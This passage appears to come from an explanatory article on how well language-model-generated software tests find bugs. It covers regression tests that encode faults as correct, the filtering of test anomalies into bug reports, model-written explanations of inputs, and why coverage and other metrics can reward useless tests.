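Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) report in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* that many tools still work this way. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries, keeping only faults that the libraries' own tests missed. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty version without seeing the correct one. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests treated the faulty behavior as correct, and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. Existing tools would have discarded the tests that revealed it.

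Between 37% and 57% of the tests that encoded a fault as correct behavior expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the tests that revealed a fault. A test that expects an error can be mistaken for a useful edge case because it looks like a careful check of an invalid input. In one example, the planted fault made an ordinary call to a SciPy function raise an error, and the model wrote a test that required the error.

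A few newer tools save tests that fail. *TestMap* (2026) stores them as evidence, since a failure may point to a bug or an unclear requirement. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for failures. In its more successful version, a model reads a proposed code change and lists ways the change could go wrong. The model then writes tests that pass on the old code and would catch those mistakes. If such a test fails on the new code, the change may contain a bug.

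The change in behaviour may also be intentional, so fixed rules and language models first assess each test failure. This step reduced human review by about 70%. The team then asked engineers about 41 test failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. But the method treats the old code as correct, so it can't find bugs that were already there. If the guesthouse's form has always accepted a party of −1, no test of this kind would report it.

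### From 526 anomalies to 8 reports

Comparing several implementations avoids relying on a single version of the code, but it produces far more disagreements than people can check. Singha and colleagues found that understanding the results had replaced writing tests as the slowest part of their work. The table tracks their tests of SMTP, the email protocol, from generation to bug reports.

| Stage | Number left | What the stage may lose |
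|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 630 | |
| Servers disagree | 526 | Mistakes that all five servers share |
| A model gives a high enough score | 84 | Real bugs that the model considers unlikely |
| One case per group | 54 | A second bug in the same group |
| Bugs reported after human review | 8 | Harmful behaviour that the standard allows |

The model's scores run from 0 to 10, and the usual threshold is 8. Scoring removes 442 anomalies, more than any other stage. The paper doesn't report how many of these were real bugs, but a tester could check a random sample. If a sample of 50 contained no real bugs, the other 392 anomalies could still plausibly include up to about two dozen.

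The next stage groups anomalies that test the same side of the same rule. The tool keeps the full list, so reviewers miss a bug only if they check just the top case in each group. For example, the HTTP request with a null byte exposed different bugs in h2o and Caddy, and a reviewer who treated the group as a single problem could have missed one.

Reviewers often combined related cases, so the 46 that did not become separate reports were not all false alarms. Reviewers can also miss a bug by following the standard too strictly. For example, the standard's rule that programs reject unexpected null bytes is only a "should", yet the developers of both servers fixed the bugs.

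A bug can also be real but not worth reporting. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had a language model test 100 Python packages and reviewed its bug reports by hand. They judged 56% of the reports valid but would have sent only 32% to the developers. Among the 21 reports that scored highest on a set of criteria, 86% were valid and 81% were worth sending. Ranking helps a team with little time, but a team that reads only the top reports will miss valid bugs further down the list.

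*AnyPoC* (2026) requires a program that demonstrates each suspected bug before a person reviews it. This removes many bugs the model imagined, but the program can't show whether the behaviour it demonstrates is wrong.

### Do explanations help?

Explaining to the tester why an input matters could make this review faster. Akbarova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 explain 20 pairs of similar inputs, each in at most 150 characters. They then asked 27 software professionals to rate the explanations from 1 to 5 for clarity, correctness, completeness and usefulness, without telling them that a model had written the explanations. About half of the raters were researchers and half were practitioners, with a median of ten years' experience. Six of them later gave interviews.

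Of all the ratings, 63.5% were positive (4 or 5) and 17% were negative (1 or 2). Ratings averaged 3.8 for correctness and 3.7 for each of the other criteria. Participants wanted explanations to state the valid behaviour first, cite a standard where one exists and give more examples from each side of the boundary.

One pair had the dates 5 August 199 and 5 August 200, which the program printed as "0199-08-05" and "0200-08-05". In GPT-4.1's explanation, the year grows from three digits to four, but both printed years have four digits. Participants' median rating for correctness was 3, so many did not clearly reject a claim they could have checked on the screen.

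This pair doesn't seem to mark a change in behaviour, because the program handles both dates the same way and several digits change at once. A model asked to explain a boundary may invent a reason when there isn't one, which makes a merely strange case look useful. The study had no comparison group without explanations and didn't measure whether people made better decisions with them.

### What each measure of success rewards wrongly

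Tests that aren't useful can raise any of the usual measures of a test set. The table uses the earlier function `confirm`, which wrongly accepts party sizes below 1 and turns a missing name into "null".

| Measure | What it can reward wrongly | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity score | Hundreds of random strings | One unusual booking among ordinary ones |
| Boundary coverage | `confirm(null, 0)` with no check of the result | Limits that nobody listed |
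| Code coverage | Calls that run every line and check nothing | A party of −1, which runs the same lines as 7 |
| Planted faults caught | A test that expects "null, party of 7" | The missing check for parties below 1 |
| Confirmed bugs | Many trivial bugs | Serious bugs still awaiting review |

Vathana and colleagues argue against judging tests by code coverage because their model-written tests caught far more real bugs than the human-written ones but covered a similar share of lines (88.5% and 84.8%). Their evidence is weak because the model had seen the fixes and the coverage figures include 23 tasks that were not among the real bugs. Earlier research cited in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) supports the conclusion better. It found that coverage does not correlate strongly with a test suite's effectiveness once suite size is taken into account, whereas catching planted faults does correlate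 with catching real ones.

A test's score for catching planted faults still depends on the original program. Testing tools normally require every test to pass on that program first, so its existing bugs count as correct behavior. A test that expects "null, party of 7" can therefore earn credit, because it will catch any planted fault that changes the text. Dropping the requirement would be worse, because a test with a nonsensical expected result would fail on every version and seem to catch every fault.

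Confirmed bugs are the most direct evidence that an edge case is useful, but the count depends on how quickly developers respond. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), developers rejected only 3 of 180 reports but had confirmed just 65 as new bugs. For database software, 26 of 32 reports were still pending. If developers confirmed all 26 as new, the number of confirmed bugs per tested feature would rise from 0.02 to 0.13.

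When a corrected version of the program exists, the fairest measure is the one Mathews and Nagappan used, which counts only tests that fail on the faulty version and pass on the corrected one. It works only for bugs that someone has already fixed. For new software, a team could count the distinct bugs that developers confirm per hour of review, weighted by severity, and check a random sample of the discarded anomalies to estimate how many bugs its filters wrongly discard.
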